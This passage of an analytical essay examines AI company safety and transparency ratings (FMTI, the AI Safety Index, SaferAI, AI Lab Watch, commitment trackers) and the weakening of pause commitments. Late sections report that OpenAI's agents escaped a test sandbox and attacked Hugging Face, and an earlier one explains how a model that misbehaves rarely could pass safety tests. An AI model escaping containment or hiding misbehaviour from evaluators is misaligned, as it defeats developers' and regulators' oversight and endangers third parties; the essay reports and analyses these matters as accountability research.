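Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are the five companies in the 2025 index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. All five ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have no incentive to be outstandingly transparent.

Earlier editions give this some support. In 2023 Meta and OpenAI were in the top group, Google and Anthropic were near the average, and Amazon was in the bottom group. By 2025 they had converged, with Amazon moving up and Meta and OpenAI moving down. Companies would move this way if they feared being rated near the bottom but saw no reward for being near the top.

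But companies could also end up in the middle group without trying. DeepSeek and Alibaba are there even though they don't belong to the Forum and filed no reports. Perhaps a large developer earns about 30 to 40 points from documents it would publish anyway. Meta lost nearly half its score and stayed in the middle partly because xAI, Midjourney and Mistral did worse.

Wan and colleagues also conclude that transparency mainly reflects how much each company cares about it, rather than pressures common to the industry. This is in some tension with their explanation of why companies score in the middle, which relies on a shared incentive. Both could be true if the incentive acts only on the largest companies. The next edition could help show whether companies deliberately avoid the bottom. If they do, a Forum member that falls into the lowest group should publish more soon afterwards, especially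 on indicators where disclosure is easy. If middling scores are only a by-product of ordinary documentation, its low rank should not affect how much it publishes.

The three highest-scoring companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Their customers may ask for the information that earns points on the index, which would give these companies a reason, one that consumer-focused developers lack, to score above the middle. Amazon has the same focus but scored in the middle, so customer demand can't be the whole explanation.

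### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute also asks companies direct questions, but it grades safety practices as well as disclosure. The 2024 grades in the table come from IEEE Spectrum, as quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a post on DeepLearning.AI's forum. The July 2025 scores come from the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025).

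| Company | 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D+ or lower | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
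| DeepSeek | not graded | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | not graded | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | not graded | F (0.33) |

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's ratings improved during 2025 and then stopped improving, while Anthropic's has barely changed since July 2025. None of them has reached a B- in three editions of the ratings over twelve months.

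DeepSeek's scores are a reason to read these movements cautiously. Its total almost tripled between July and December 2025, then fell most of the way back. Its Risk Assessment grade went from an F to a D and back to an F. The institute noted in December that DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about frontier risks and that the company had contributed to safety standards, which may explain some of the rise. But the panel also grew from six reviewers to eight, and the two new reviewers may have graded Chinese companies differently from the others.

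Meta made the most convincing progress. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits it with a more detailed safety framework, more internal and external testing, and rewards for people who report flaws that could lead to catastrophes. Meta's grades rose in four of the six domains. Its rise from sixth to fourth place is weaker evidence of progress, because xAI and Z.ai fell so far that Meta's December score would also have earned fourth place in July 2026. Its Current Harms grade fell from a D+ to a D-, and one reviewer cited a jury finding of $375 million over children's safety.

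xAI lost ground in four domains, and its F in Current Harms stayed an F. Reviewers criticised reports that users had generated sexual images of children and undressed people in photographs with Grok, its chatbot. They also found that xAI's safety framework named no body with authority to act when a model reached a danger threshold.

Not every company regularly answers the institute's questionnaire. Anthropic and Google DeepMind began to answer in the December 2025 edition, and Meta in July 2026. But xAI, which had answered every earlier survey, stopped. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not answer either of the last two surveys. Tegmark told AFP that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without getting a response, according to NDTV.

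SaferAI's ratings changed little over a shorter period. Anthropic went from 35% in July 2025 to 34% in December, and xAI from 18% to 16%. Anthropic kept its top rank even though its framework had weakened in places. SaferAI's founder had criticised it for removing commitments on insider threats in May 2025.

A developer that copied its peers' best provisions would score only 51% on SaferAI's scale. For 82 of the FMTI's indicators in 2023 and 96 in 2024, at least one developer earned the point. A company that copied every peer's best disclosures could therefore have scored 96 in 2024, when the actual leader scored 85. Companies could have become almost fully transparent by imitation, but imitation would take their safety frameworks only about halfway to SaferAI's standard. To get further, a developer would have to write stronger provisions than any of its peers has.

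### What happened to the institute's advice

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute told each company how to improve its future scores. It did not review that advice item by item a year later, but readers can compare its advice to the three leading companies with its findings in the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025 Edition* (2025) and in 2026.

| Company | Advice in July 2025 | Result by July 2026 | Basis |
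|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publish its full whistleblowing policy | Done | One of only two companies with a published policy |
| Anthropic | Explain how each test relates to a specific risk | Partly done | Reviewers praised its tests, but one found no discussion of how leading companies choose risks |
| OpenAI | Rebuild its safety teams and recommit to its original mission | Not shown | Not among the progress the institute credits to OpenAI |
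| OpenAI | Preserve the strength of its nonprofit governance | Partly done | A new structure drew criticism, though reviewers preferred it to a purely for-profit company |
| Google DeepMind | Publish its full whistleblowing policy | Partly done | Shared details with the institute but did not publish the policy |
| Google DeepMind | Publish test results for models without safety guardrails | Partly done | Leaders test such versions, but Google DeepMind's model cards give less detail than its rivals' |
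| Google DeepMind | Coordinate its safety team with Google's policy team | Not done | Reviewers found Google "largely uncooperative on policy" |
| Google DeepMind | Invest in outside testing and disclose more about it | Partly done | It has outside testers but pays them, and has no formal audit |
| All three | Publish a concrete plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | Not done | Reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" |

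Only one item is clearly done, and it is among the easiest. The "partly done" verdicts are generous because they count any step in the recommended direction, including steps the company may have planned before July 2025. The two items marked "not done" would require a company to change its political conduct or solve an unsolved problem.

In December 2025, the institute asked Anthropic to replace qualitative danger thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and it repeated the request almost word for word in July 2026. It also asked OpenAI in December to lobby less against state AI safety laws. Seven months later, its reviewers noted that OpenAI had opposed California's SB 53, had reversed its position on Illinois legislation within a month, and was connected to the political fund Leading the Future. Meta, by contrast, followed the institute's advice to complete the survey.

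At least one safety practice declined. In July 2025 the institute praised Anthropic for running the only human-participant trials of biological risk, which measure whether people with access to a model get further with a dangerous task than people without it. In July 2026 the institute found that no company had run such a trial for the flagship model it was assessing. Anthropic's Risk Assessment grade was a C+ in both editions, with a B in between, so comparing only the two summer grades would not reveal the decline.

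#### Whistleblowing policies

Public whistleblowing policies are the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because the institute gave several companies the same advice at the same time. In July 2025, only OpenAI had published its full policy, and the institute told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to do the same. Anthropic gave the institute more details for the December edition and promised to publish its policy soon, which it had done by July 2026. By then, Google DeepMind and Meta had only shared details or published related documents. xAI had not published a policy either, and its governance grade had fallen from a C- to an F over the year.

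One in four is a modest success rate for advice that takes a company so little effort to follow. Still, the index plausibly helped at Anthropic, because the institute made a specific request, and the company responded to the institute itself and then published its policy. The institute reports that OpenAI published its policy only after journalists had revealed very restrictive non-disparagement clauses, which threaten employees who criticise the company. The institute could then hold the other companies to OpenAI's example, so press investigation may have helped the index indirectly.

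The published whistleblowing policies also have major gaps. According to the Future of Life Institute, they offer several channels for complaints, including anonymous ones, and cover violations of a company's safety framework. But even the best policies score at or near zero on how the company should investigate a complaint and check that the system works. Reviewers also found that companies do not always follow their policies in how they treat employees, citing retaliation complaints at Google DeepMind and the alleged firing of Ryan Beiermeister at OpenAI.

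Anthropic's governance grade rose from a B- in December 2025 to a B in July 2026, in the first edition after it published the policy. The new policy may have helped, although the panel had also changed. The grade was still lower than the A- of July 2025, when Anthropic had no public policy. However, the institute has since moved its lobbying indicator out of the governance domain, so the two grades don't cover quite the same things.

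### The withdrawal of pause commitments

In the most important change of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all retreated from their pause commitments, contrary to what the raters had asked for. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with a commitment to consider pausing under conditions that depend on competitors. OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors' actions. The institute judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had moved in the same direction.

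Conditional promises of this kind have a logical weakness. Suppose two companies each promise to pause if the other does. Both keep their word if both pause, but also if neither does. The promises don't determine which will happen, and neither company has to pause first. With four companies the problem is harder, because a single refusal releases the other three.

In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. The institute notes that these statements apply only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. The statements also don't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. The companies have replaced promises they could keep on their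 own with support for a pause that needs an international agreement.

There is a reasonable case for the change. A pause by one developer may do little to reduce the overall danger if a less careful rival takes the lead, and a promise that everyone expects the company to break is of little use. But one of the institute's reviewers argued that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", because other companies can now cite it. The panel wants the commitments to be unilateral again. The disagreement is about whether a leading company that stopped would persuade others to stop or would simply be overtaken, and the ratings contain no evidence on that.

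The index barely penalised the withdrawal. Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from a C+ in December to a B- in July, the best in the domain. Reviewers valued its detailed definitions, threat modelling and provisions for outside review. OpenAI kept its C+, Meta rose from a D+ to a C-, and only Google DeepMind fell, from a C+ to a C. A company can thus earn a better grade by writing a longer and clearer framework, even if it removes the most demanding promise, because the index combines so many features of a framework into one letter.

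A rater could prevent this by capping the domain grade, for example at a C, for any company that withdraws a major commitment without replacing it with one of similar force. But a developer that had never made a pause commitment would avoid the cap, and companies might learn to promise less.

### What caused the changes

Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that it is very difficult to know why a company changed its behaviour, because companies rarely give their reasons and several causes usually act at once. They claim only that their index "likely contributes" to greater transparency. The evidence that a rating had an influence is much stronger for some of these changes than for others.

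The evidence that ratings caused a change is strongest for the new disclosures of 2024, because the companies made them in documents written to answer the index's questions. Some companies might eventually have published the information elsewhere, but a new law or a scandal is unlikely to have led 14 developers to cover the same 100 indicators within six months.

It is harder to credit ratings for the fuller safety frameworks. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute had asked for many of the additions, but the companies also faced deadlines under European and American laws. Those laws may also explain why companies improved their documents and weakened their promises at the same time. A developer that must publish a framework has a reason to write more, but also to remove any promise it might later have to defend to a regulator. If the laws were the main cause, frameworks should have improved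 most on the points the laws require and little on points that only the raters care about, such as SaferAI's numerical risk tolerance. Frameworks still lack quantitative thresholds, which fits that prediction.

California's SB 53, which protects employees who report serious risks, may also have influenced Anthropic's decision on whistleblowing. But Google DeepMind and Meta also operate in California and still had not published full policies, so the law alone doesn't explain the difference. Anthropic may also have been more willing from the start.

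Meta's improvement coincided with a change of leadership, after which reviewers noticed a shift in its attitude to the risks of advanced AI. The new leaders might have answered the survey and expanded testing whatever grade the company had received. They might equally have done so because the D they inherited was embarrassing and easy to improve. The grade is consistent with both explanations, so telling them apart would take other evidence, such as an internal memo or an interview.

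Competition best explains the weaker pause commitments, because the companies wrote their competitors into the new terms. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The ratings gave companies a reason to keep the stronger commitments, but did not prevent the change. Conceivably, they made matters slightly worse, since a company that expects outsiders to record every broken promise has a reason to withdraw a promise before it has to break it. Nothing the companies have said supports this, and competition is enough to explain the change.

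### A study that could separate the causes

The researcher Lauren Kogen studied the 2018 edition of Ranking Digital Rights, an index that ranked 26 technology companies on how they treat privacy and free expression. According to Bommasani and colleagues, she read the project's internal documents, interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, among others, and concluded that the index had a clear influence. Someone could study AI ratings the same way by asking staff at AI developers which documents they took to their managers, and when. Dated emails and drafts would be more convincing than interviews, because interviewees can misremember or flatter the researcher.

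Another approach compares companies that a rater has already assessed with companies it assesses for the first time. In 2017 an audit found that face recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii were much less accurate for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini tested those three companies again, along with Amazon and Kairos. The first three had narrowed their gaps considerably, while the gaps at Amazon and Kairos were about as large as those found at the other companies in 2017. Industry-wide progress should have narrowed the gaps at Amazon and Kairos too.

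As in the face recognition audit, companies that had been rated before did better in the FMTI's 2025 results, with about 49 points for returning companies and 22 for newcomers. This gap may not be due to the earlier ratings, because none of the newcomers filed a report, two are Chinese companies working under different rules, and nobody knows how the newcomers would have scored in 2023. The face recognition audit was also limited, with only five companies, but it had a great advantage over the AI ratings because the researchers could test the systems themselves instead of relying on what the companies disclosed.

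A rater could run a better experiment on its own indicators. With nearly every large developer already rated, there are few unrated companies to compare them with, but a rater can still leave some practices out. It would write a set of new indicators, announce a randomly chosen half to the companies, and secretly score the other half. A year later it would calculate

**effect = (announced after − announced before) − (secret after − secret before)**

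If a rater announces a randomly chosen half of its new indicators and keeps the other half secret, a new law, a scandal or a change of leadership should affect both halves about equally. In a hypothetical index with 13 companies and 60 new indicators, each company at first fails 20 of the 30 indicators in each half, for a total of 260 failures per half. If the companies then fixed 52 of the failures on announced indicators and 26 of those on secret ones, they would have fixed 20% and 10%, and the rater could attribute about ten percentage points of the improvement to the announcement.

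The estimate would probably be too low, because a company that rewrites a document to satisfy an announced indicator may satisfy a secret one by accident. It would also be less precise than one would expect from 260 gaps, because one decision by a company can fill many gaps at once. The rater would have to leave half its indicators out of the published score for a year, withholding information that readers could have used.

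The experiment would work best for disclosures and policies, which a rater can divide into many separate items. A pause commitment is a single decision that a company makes rarely, with its competitors in mind. To learn whether a rating influenced that decision at all, a researcher would need to know what the company's leaders discussed beforehand.

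## Helping researchers track what developers do

Somebody had to compare four companies' new safety frameworks with the old ones to notice that the companies had weakened their pause commitments. A developer that rewrites a policy has little reason to list what it removed, so researchers need a sourced and dated record of what developers have said and done. Scores mainly help them find things in that record.

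Stein-Perlman regarded his 2025 scorecard mostly as a record of what developers do, but he defended its many numbers when a reader questioned them. He argued in the comments on *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that the numbers "convey a lot of real info" that more cautious alternatives would lose. Visitors can click on a row, column or cell to see the material behind it, and one of the site's designers suggested starting where the scores vary most or are unusually high or low.

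### Building the record

Stein-Perlman started from a list of recommended actions, so readers can see which subjects companies avoid. A summary of the companies' own documents would leave those subjects out.

A record also has to include the exact terms of a promise. In a comment on the 2024 launch post, a reader objected that the site gave OpenAI no credit for its "huge" commitment of 20% of its computing power to the team working on the control of future AI systems. Stein-Perlman replied that OpenAI had promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, for use over four years. Suppose OpenAI had one unit of capacity in the first year and doubled it every year, for a total of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units over the four years. A fifth of the original unit each year would come to 0.8 units, about 5% of the total. If the promise covered a fifth of the first year's capacity spread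 over all four years, the share would be about 1%.

Web pages change, so researchers need dates and archived copies. The Future of Life Institute chose the companies for its July 2026 index partly from a leaderboard of models as it stood on 11 April. Its report links to an archived copy, so readers can check the ranking the institute used.

Old records can also preserve facts that a company no longer publishes. AI21 Labs has stopped disclosing how much computation and energy it used for training, but Wan and colleagues still list 6 × 10²³ calculations and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours.

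Readers help correct a record if they can see how it works. One reader of the launch post pointed out that some of AI Lab Watch's release criteria were impossible to meet with open weights, even for a model that posed little risk. Stein-Perlman agreed that this was a flaw. Another reader wanted to try different weightings for the categories, and he made a spreadsheet of the scores for this.

### The entry on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

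OpenAI published the second version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, on 15 April 2025. Three days later, Stein-Perlman posted an analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. It is a good example of what a specialist can learn from a record but not from a grade.

The new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model that reaches High triggers security controls and, in some areas, other safeguards. OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a model that reaches Critical. Stein-Perlman compared the framework with the earlier version and recorded the changes.

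| Subject | First version | April 2025 version | Stein-Perlman's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Independent third parties will audit the test results | Outside review if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it | Weaker but more honest, since OpenAI ignored the earlier promise |
| Testing models fine-tuned for misuse | Promised | No details on how OpenAI draws out abilities | OpenAI ignored the earlier promise |
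| Forecasting dangerous abilities | OpenAI would forecast them and prepare safeguards early | Hardly mentioned | The first version was better |
| Models that act against their developer's intentions | One sentence | Safeguards that cover some use inside the company | Much better, but too vague |
| Checking safeguards against misuse | Repeat the ability tests with safeguards on | Several kinds of evidence, including robustness | The first version was "deeply confused" |
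| Persuasion | A risk category | Removed | Seems right |

Press coverage focused on the change in the last row. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) wrote for Fortune under a headline saying that OpenAI no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. Stein-Perlman gave this change one line in a footnote. Fortune's choice was reasonable, because many more people worry about disinformation than about who audits a test. But the lapsed promise of an audit matters more to a researcher deciding how far to trust OpenAI's next framework.

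In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. Stein-Perlman objected that the standard was still extremely vague, because sufficiently minimizing the risk would be the right standard for a model of any ability. He also found that the biological threshold did not specify what share of novices a model must be able to help, which could be 0.01% or all of them.

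His main technical objection was that OpenAI would count a model's behaviour in tests as evidence that the model is under control. A model that misbehaves only rarely could pass these tests and still do harm after release. For example, if a model took a catastrophic action in one task in a million, a test of 10,000 tasks would have about a 1% chance of catching it. Over 100 million tasks after release, the company should expect about 100 such actions.

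The entry also shows why readers need the text as well as the verdict, since the same text can reasonably support different verdicts. The new framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer has already released a system without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to prove it. Stein-Perlman called this section good, mainly because it would make OpenAI admit publicly what it was doing. But in July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers treated conditions that depend on competitors as part of the retreat from pause commitments.

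Stein-Perlman calls OpenAI "very untrustworthy on AI safety" in the same post, which might put off a reader who wanted a neutral source. But he quotes enough of both versions that such a reader could still use his comparison.

### What the commitment trackers found

A commitment tracker records what a company promised and whether it kept its promises. Stein-Perlman added a page of companies' commitments to his site in May 2024, according to the list of posts in his newsletter, *AI Lab Watch*. He kept the page separate from the scorecard. Two larger exercises followed in 2025.

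At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would adopt policies for testing their models against danger thresholds by the next summit, in February 2025. That month The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, reported that most of the sixteen, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. The nonprofit's Seoul Commitment Tracker graded each company, but the tracker's maker, like Stein-Perlman, advised readers not to take the grades too seriously.

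The tracker's maker also checked the policies for exceptions. Meta promised security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable", and Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. A tracker that only recorded whether a company had published a policy would have missed both conditions.

Researchers can also use records that don't grade developers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the contents of companies' policies and counts how many have been published. By August 2025, four more companies had joined the original sixteen signatories, and twelve companies had published policies. At least eight of the twenty signatories therefore still had not published one, more than a year after the first promises.

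*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines an earlier set of promises, the eight commitments that companies made to the US government in 2023. The researchers wrote a detailed rubric for these commitments and used it to score each company's publicly disclosed behaviour. Scores differed greatly, with OpenAI's the highest at 83%.

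These results sound more favourable than the Midas Project's, but the two projects counted differently. The White House study gave partial credit, while the Midas Project reported how many companies had met every component. Suppose a promise has eight components and a company has an 83% chance of meeting each, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all eight is 0.83⁸, or about 23%, so it could score well in the White House study and still fail by the Midas Project's measure.

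OpenAI's 83% score is also compatible with Stein-Perlman's charge that the company ignored its promise of independent audits, because that promise came from OpenAI's own framework and the White House study covered a different set of promises. Each project covers only the promises on its list, so neither is a good guide to whether a company generally keeps its word.

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a version of SaferAI's December study, concluded that the commitments in current frameworks are often so vague that outsiders struggle to determine whether a company has kept them. A tracker can give such commitments a separate verdict, "cannot tell". Otherwise it has to either credit the company for a vague promise or accuse it of breaking one it may have kept in private.

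### Checking the companies' test results

In May 2025 Stein-Perlman opened a second site, AISafetyClaims.org, to examine what companies concluded from tests of their models' dangerous abilities. His announcement, *New website analyzing AI companies’ model evals*, gave examples from five companies:

- OpenAI wrote that its models were only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. But its o3 model did well on one of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain which results would have changed its mind.
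- Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its early-warning threshold for cyberattacks but not the danger threshold itself. It did not disclose where either threshold lay.
- Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 24% on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and that an older Claude model scored 21%. METR had previously got 51% from the older model.
- Meta concluded from low scores that language models were unlikely to disrupt cybersecurity. Other researchers let the models reason step by step and use tools, which raised the score on one test from 5% to 100%.
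- xAI did not test for dangerous abilities. In February it had promised an updated policy within three months, and it missed the deadline.

The Anthropic and Meta examples show that a low score can result from weak testing. Anthropic's older model apparently scored 30 points higher when METR tested it than when Anthropic did, ten times the gap between Anthropic's two models. Anthropic warned that infrastructure differences meant its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, but it didn't say how much of the 30-point gap they explained.

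Test results also depend on how many attempts the model gets. Anthropic had once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, but for one programming benchmark it reported results from a single try. A model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of passing within ten. Stein-Perlman thought using a single try was unreasonable for a safety test, but noted that a reasonable person at Anthropic disagreed with him.

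He put the general finding in the title of a June 2025 post, *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*. The companies usually didn't explain why their results, which often looked strong, showed that a model was safe. Outsiders therefore had too little reason to believe that the models were safe, though this doesn't prove that they were dangerous.

In a later post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman recorded that within three months Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities. Their case for safety now depended on blocking harmful answers and preventing theft of the model. This change fits his earlier criticism, but it doesn't prove he was right about the older models, because the companies had released more capable ones in the meantime.

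### Who uses the records

The best-documented user of a rater's research is another rater, the Future of Life Institute. For its July 2026 index, the institute extended AI Lab Watch's list of safety research with later papers and work by companies the site did not cover. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that helps people in the industry report risks, supported the index's research on whistleblowing policies, and SaferAI supported its research on safety frameworks. Specialists with small audiences can thus influence grades that newspapers report. They can also pass on mistakes, since a paper missing from the original list may stay missing when a second project copies it.

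Journalists mostly work from other people's summaries of this material. Axios based its July 2026 story on the institute's findings and repeated the reviewers' complaint that companies were "moving the goalposts". Its readers could learn that the frameworks had changed without comparing any themselves.

Writers with specialist readers sometimes consult the record directly. An index of the blog Astral Codex Ten lists two mentions of *AI Lab Watch* in 2025. In one, the blog relays Stein-Perlman's argument that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, might be powerless. The argument came from an article about the trust's rules, and a reader could follow it without knowing Anthropic's score.

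There is much less evidence that company staff and job candidates use the ratings. Stein-Perlman evidently hoped to reach staff, since he offered safety consultations to employees of AI companies in July 2024. A detailed record could help employees argue for more disclosure. For example, Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI earned only two points in 2025 that Anthropic did not, one for disclosures about its reward programme for people who report flaws and one for disclosures about its policy on keeping and deleting user data. An Anthropic employee who asks for those two disclosures can show that a competitor already makes them.

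Researchers need accurate quotations more than newspaper readers do, because one misquotation will make them doubt the other entries. To study change, they also need definitions that stay the same from year to year. Even small revisions can cause confusion. A company that copied all its peers' best practices would score 51% in one version of SaferAI's December 2025 study and 54% in another, so anyone citing the figure has to name the version.

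### AI agents as evidence gatherers

Keeping such records takes a lot of work. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index took its team a year, including time spent dealing with companies. Because six companies did not file their own reports, the team had to search public documents for answers to up to 600 questions. The team tried using AI agents, which search the web and read documents with little supervision.

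Wan and colleagues found that the agents meaningfully improved the search but could not replace people. The team still reviewed every piece of information the agents retrieved. This finding applies to agents from 2025, and newer ones are probably better at searching.

People who review what an agent found can catch false positives, such as a document about the wrong model, but not disclosures the agent missed. Suppose a company has disclosed enough for 40 of the 100 indicators and the agent finds 90% of these. Reviewers would confirm only 36, so the company would lose four points, twice Amazon's reported fall between 2024 and 2025. A team could estimate this error by having people search independently for disclosures on a random sample of indicators and counting what the agent missed. Asking companies to correct their entries also helps, but only when they reply.

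AI agents may be more useful for keeping a record current than for scoring it. An agent could compare a company's policy pages with archived copies every day and alert a person to any change. The person would still have to judge whether the company had fixed a typo or withdrawn a promise.

### Secrecy and stale entries

A record based on public documents has gaps wherever companies publish nothing, and asking the companies directly may not fill them. *Questions for labs* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) reports that questions sent to several companies a week earlier had received almost no replies. One person gave a very limited answer in a personal capacity. The Future of Life Institute got survey answers from five of nine companies in 2026. Researchers can use a record that few people have heard of, but companies seem more willing to answer an organisation whose grades appear in the press.

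Records also go out of date quickly. The entry stating that xAI did not test for dangerous abilities was wrong within months, once the company began describing its models as potentially dangerous. A researcher who found the old entry without its date would have misjudged xAI. Even an active project can fall behind. Stein-Perlman's newsletter lists no posts between 4 November 2024 and 18 April 2025, a period that includes the month when the Seoul policies were due.

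The July 2026 index shows how outdated information can spread. AISafetyClaims.org had last been updated on 1 September 2025 and AI Lab Watch on 15 September, more than eight months before the institute stopped collecting evidence. The institute gave both dates and itself filled the gap in the research list. But its overview of related projects mentions only the first two editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, not the third, which came out in December 2025.

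### Whether it matters that researchers know

Stein-Perlman himself has doubted that better information changes much. In *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, he wrote that people discussed which companies had a safety framework but paid almost no attention to what the frameworks said or whether companies followed them. A year later, after arguing in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* that the companies' test reports mostly did not support their claims, he asked "So what?" and answered, "I don't know." He didn't expect test results to have much effect on companies' safeguards or releases, and he doubted that they helped governments.

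Few people besides experts read these documents, and many who understand them work for AI companies or hope to, so they have a reason to keep their criticism private. Even a finding that everyone in the field knows may therefore put less pressure on a company than one would expect.

The case for keeping records anyway is that nobody knows in advance which promise will matter. OpenAI drew little attention when it dropped its commitment to independent audits, but anyone negotiating a new audit promise with the company now has good reason to ask what happened to the old one. It is harder to establish whether such records have ever changed a company's decision. Their clearest documented effect is on the evidence the Future of Life Institute uses to grade developers, and this could have changed a developer's conduct only through the resulting grade.

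## Use by lawmakers and regulators

A record of a developer's promises is more useful once a law requires the developer to keep them. Before such a law exists, a rating can give legislators evidence that companies do too little voluntarily, and definitions to use in drafting, as the founders of the Foundation Model Transparency Index hoped. Afterward, an enforcement official can use the evidence behind the rating to decide which company to investigate. The official needs the exact wording of the promise that a company may have broken, which a letter grade doesn't provide.

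Wan and colleagues use their index to argue that some subjects may need legislation because they don't expect market forces to make companies more open about them. These include many of the subjects on which they found companies most secretive: training data, computing power, how people use the models after release, and the effects of that use.

### Whether ratings have shaped any law

Wan and colleagues also write that their 2023 index "was incorporated into" the EU AI Act's transparency requirements for general-purpose models and the Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress. They cite two news articles to show that the press covered the index, but cite nothing to support the claim about policy.

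The index can't be the origin of the Act's duty to summarise copyrighted training data, because the European Parliament's text already contained that duty in June 2023, four months before the index came out. The index could still have affected the wording in the two months before negotiators agreed on the Act that December.

The founders had also objected that the draft neglected data labour. Annex XI of the final Act, which lists what a company must document about a general-purpose model, still omits what data workers earn, though it includes the computing power used in training and the model's energy consumption. The Act requires companies to give this documentation to regulators on request, but does not require them to publish it.

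Someone could test the claim more thoroughly by looking for items that appear in the index and the final Act but not in the June text. A match wouldn't prove that the index was the source, since many researchers and campaigners were asking for similar disclosures. A dated drafting note, or a negotiator who remembered taking a definition from the index, would be much better evidence. Similarly, if the American bill cited the index, that would show a drafter had read it, but the drafter might have already wanted the duty and found the citation afterwards.

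Officials who confront a company seem to rely more on other sources than on safety ratings. In August 2026 several state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about its agents' attack on Hugging Face (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They criticised the company for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated, and cited articles from Reuters and Tom's Hardware in the letter's notes. News reports are more useful for an account of recent events than an index published twice a year.

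KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* covered the attack and the gaps in the state's rules, and it also reported the AI Safety Index's finding on weakened pause commitments. California lawmakers may well have read the article, but that isn't evidence that the index changed a vote.

The index's reviewers may have more influence through direct contact with officials than through the published index. According to the Future of Life Institute, Robert Trager regularly advises government leaders, Yi Zeng serves on a United Nations advisory body on AI, and Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. They can pass on what they learn from grading companies without mentioning the index. If they do, the index has more influence than citations suggest, but that influence is almost impossible to separate from the advice they would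 have given anyway.

### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that major developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must not make misleading statements about their compliance. The framework must describe how the company will prevent catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. A company can choose its own rules and change them, but it must follow them while they are in force.

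SB 53 also requires developers to notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. According to KQED, this requirement covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running when its agents escaped. OpenAI therefore had no duty under SB 53 to report the attack on Hugging Face. Even when the law does cover an incident, the developer has to notify only the state, so raters may learn nothing about it.

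New York's RAISE Act requires developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI places similar obligations on the companies that sign it, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, April 2026). Gallagher objects that all these rules leave companies to decide what their frameworks contain and to check their own compliance.

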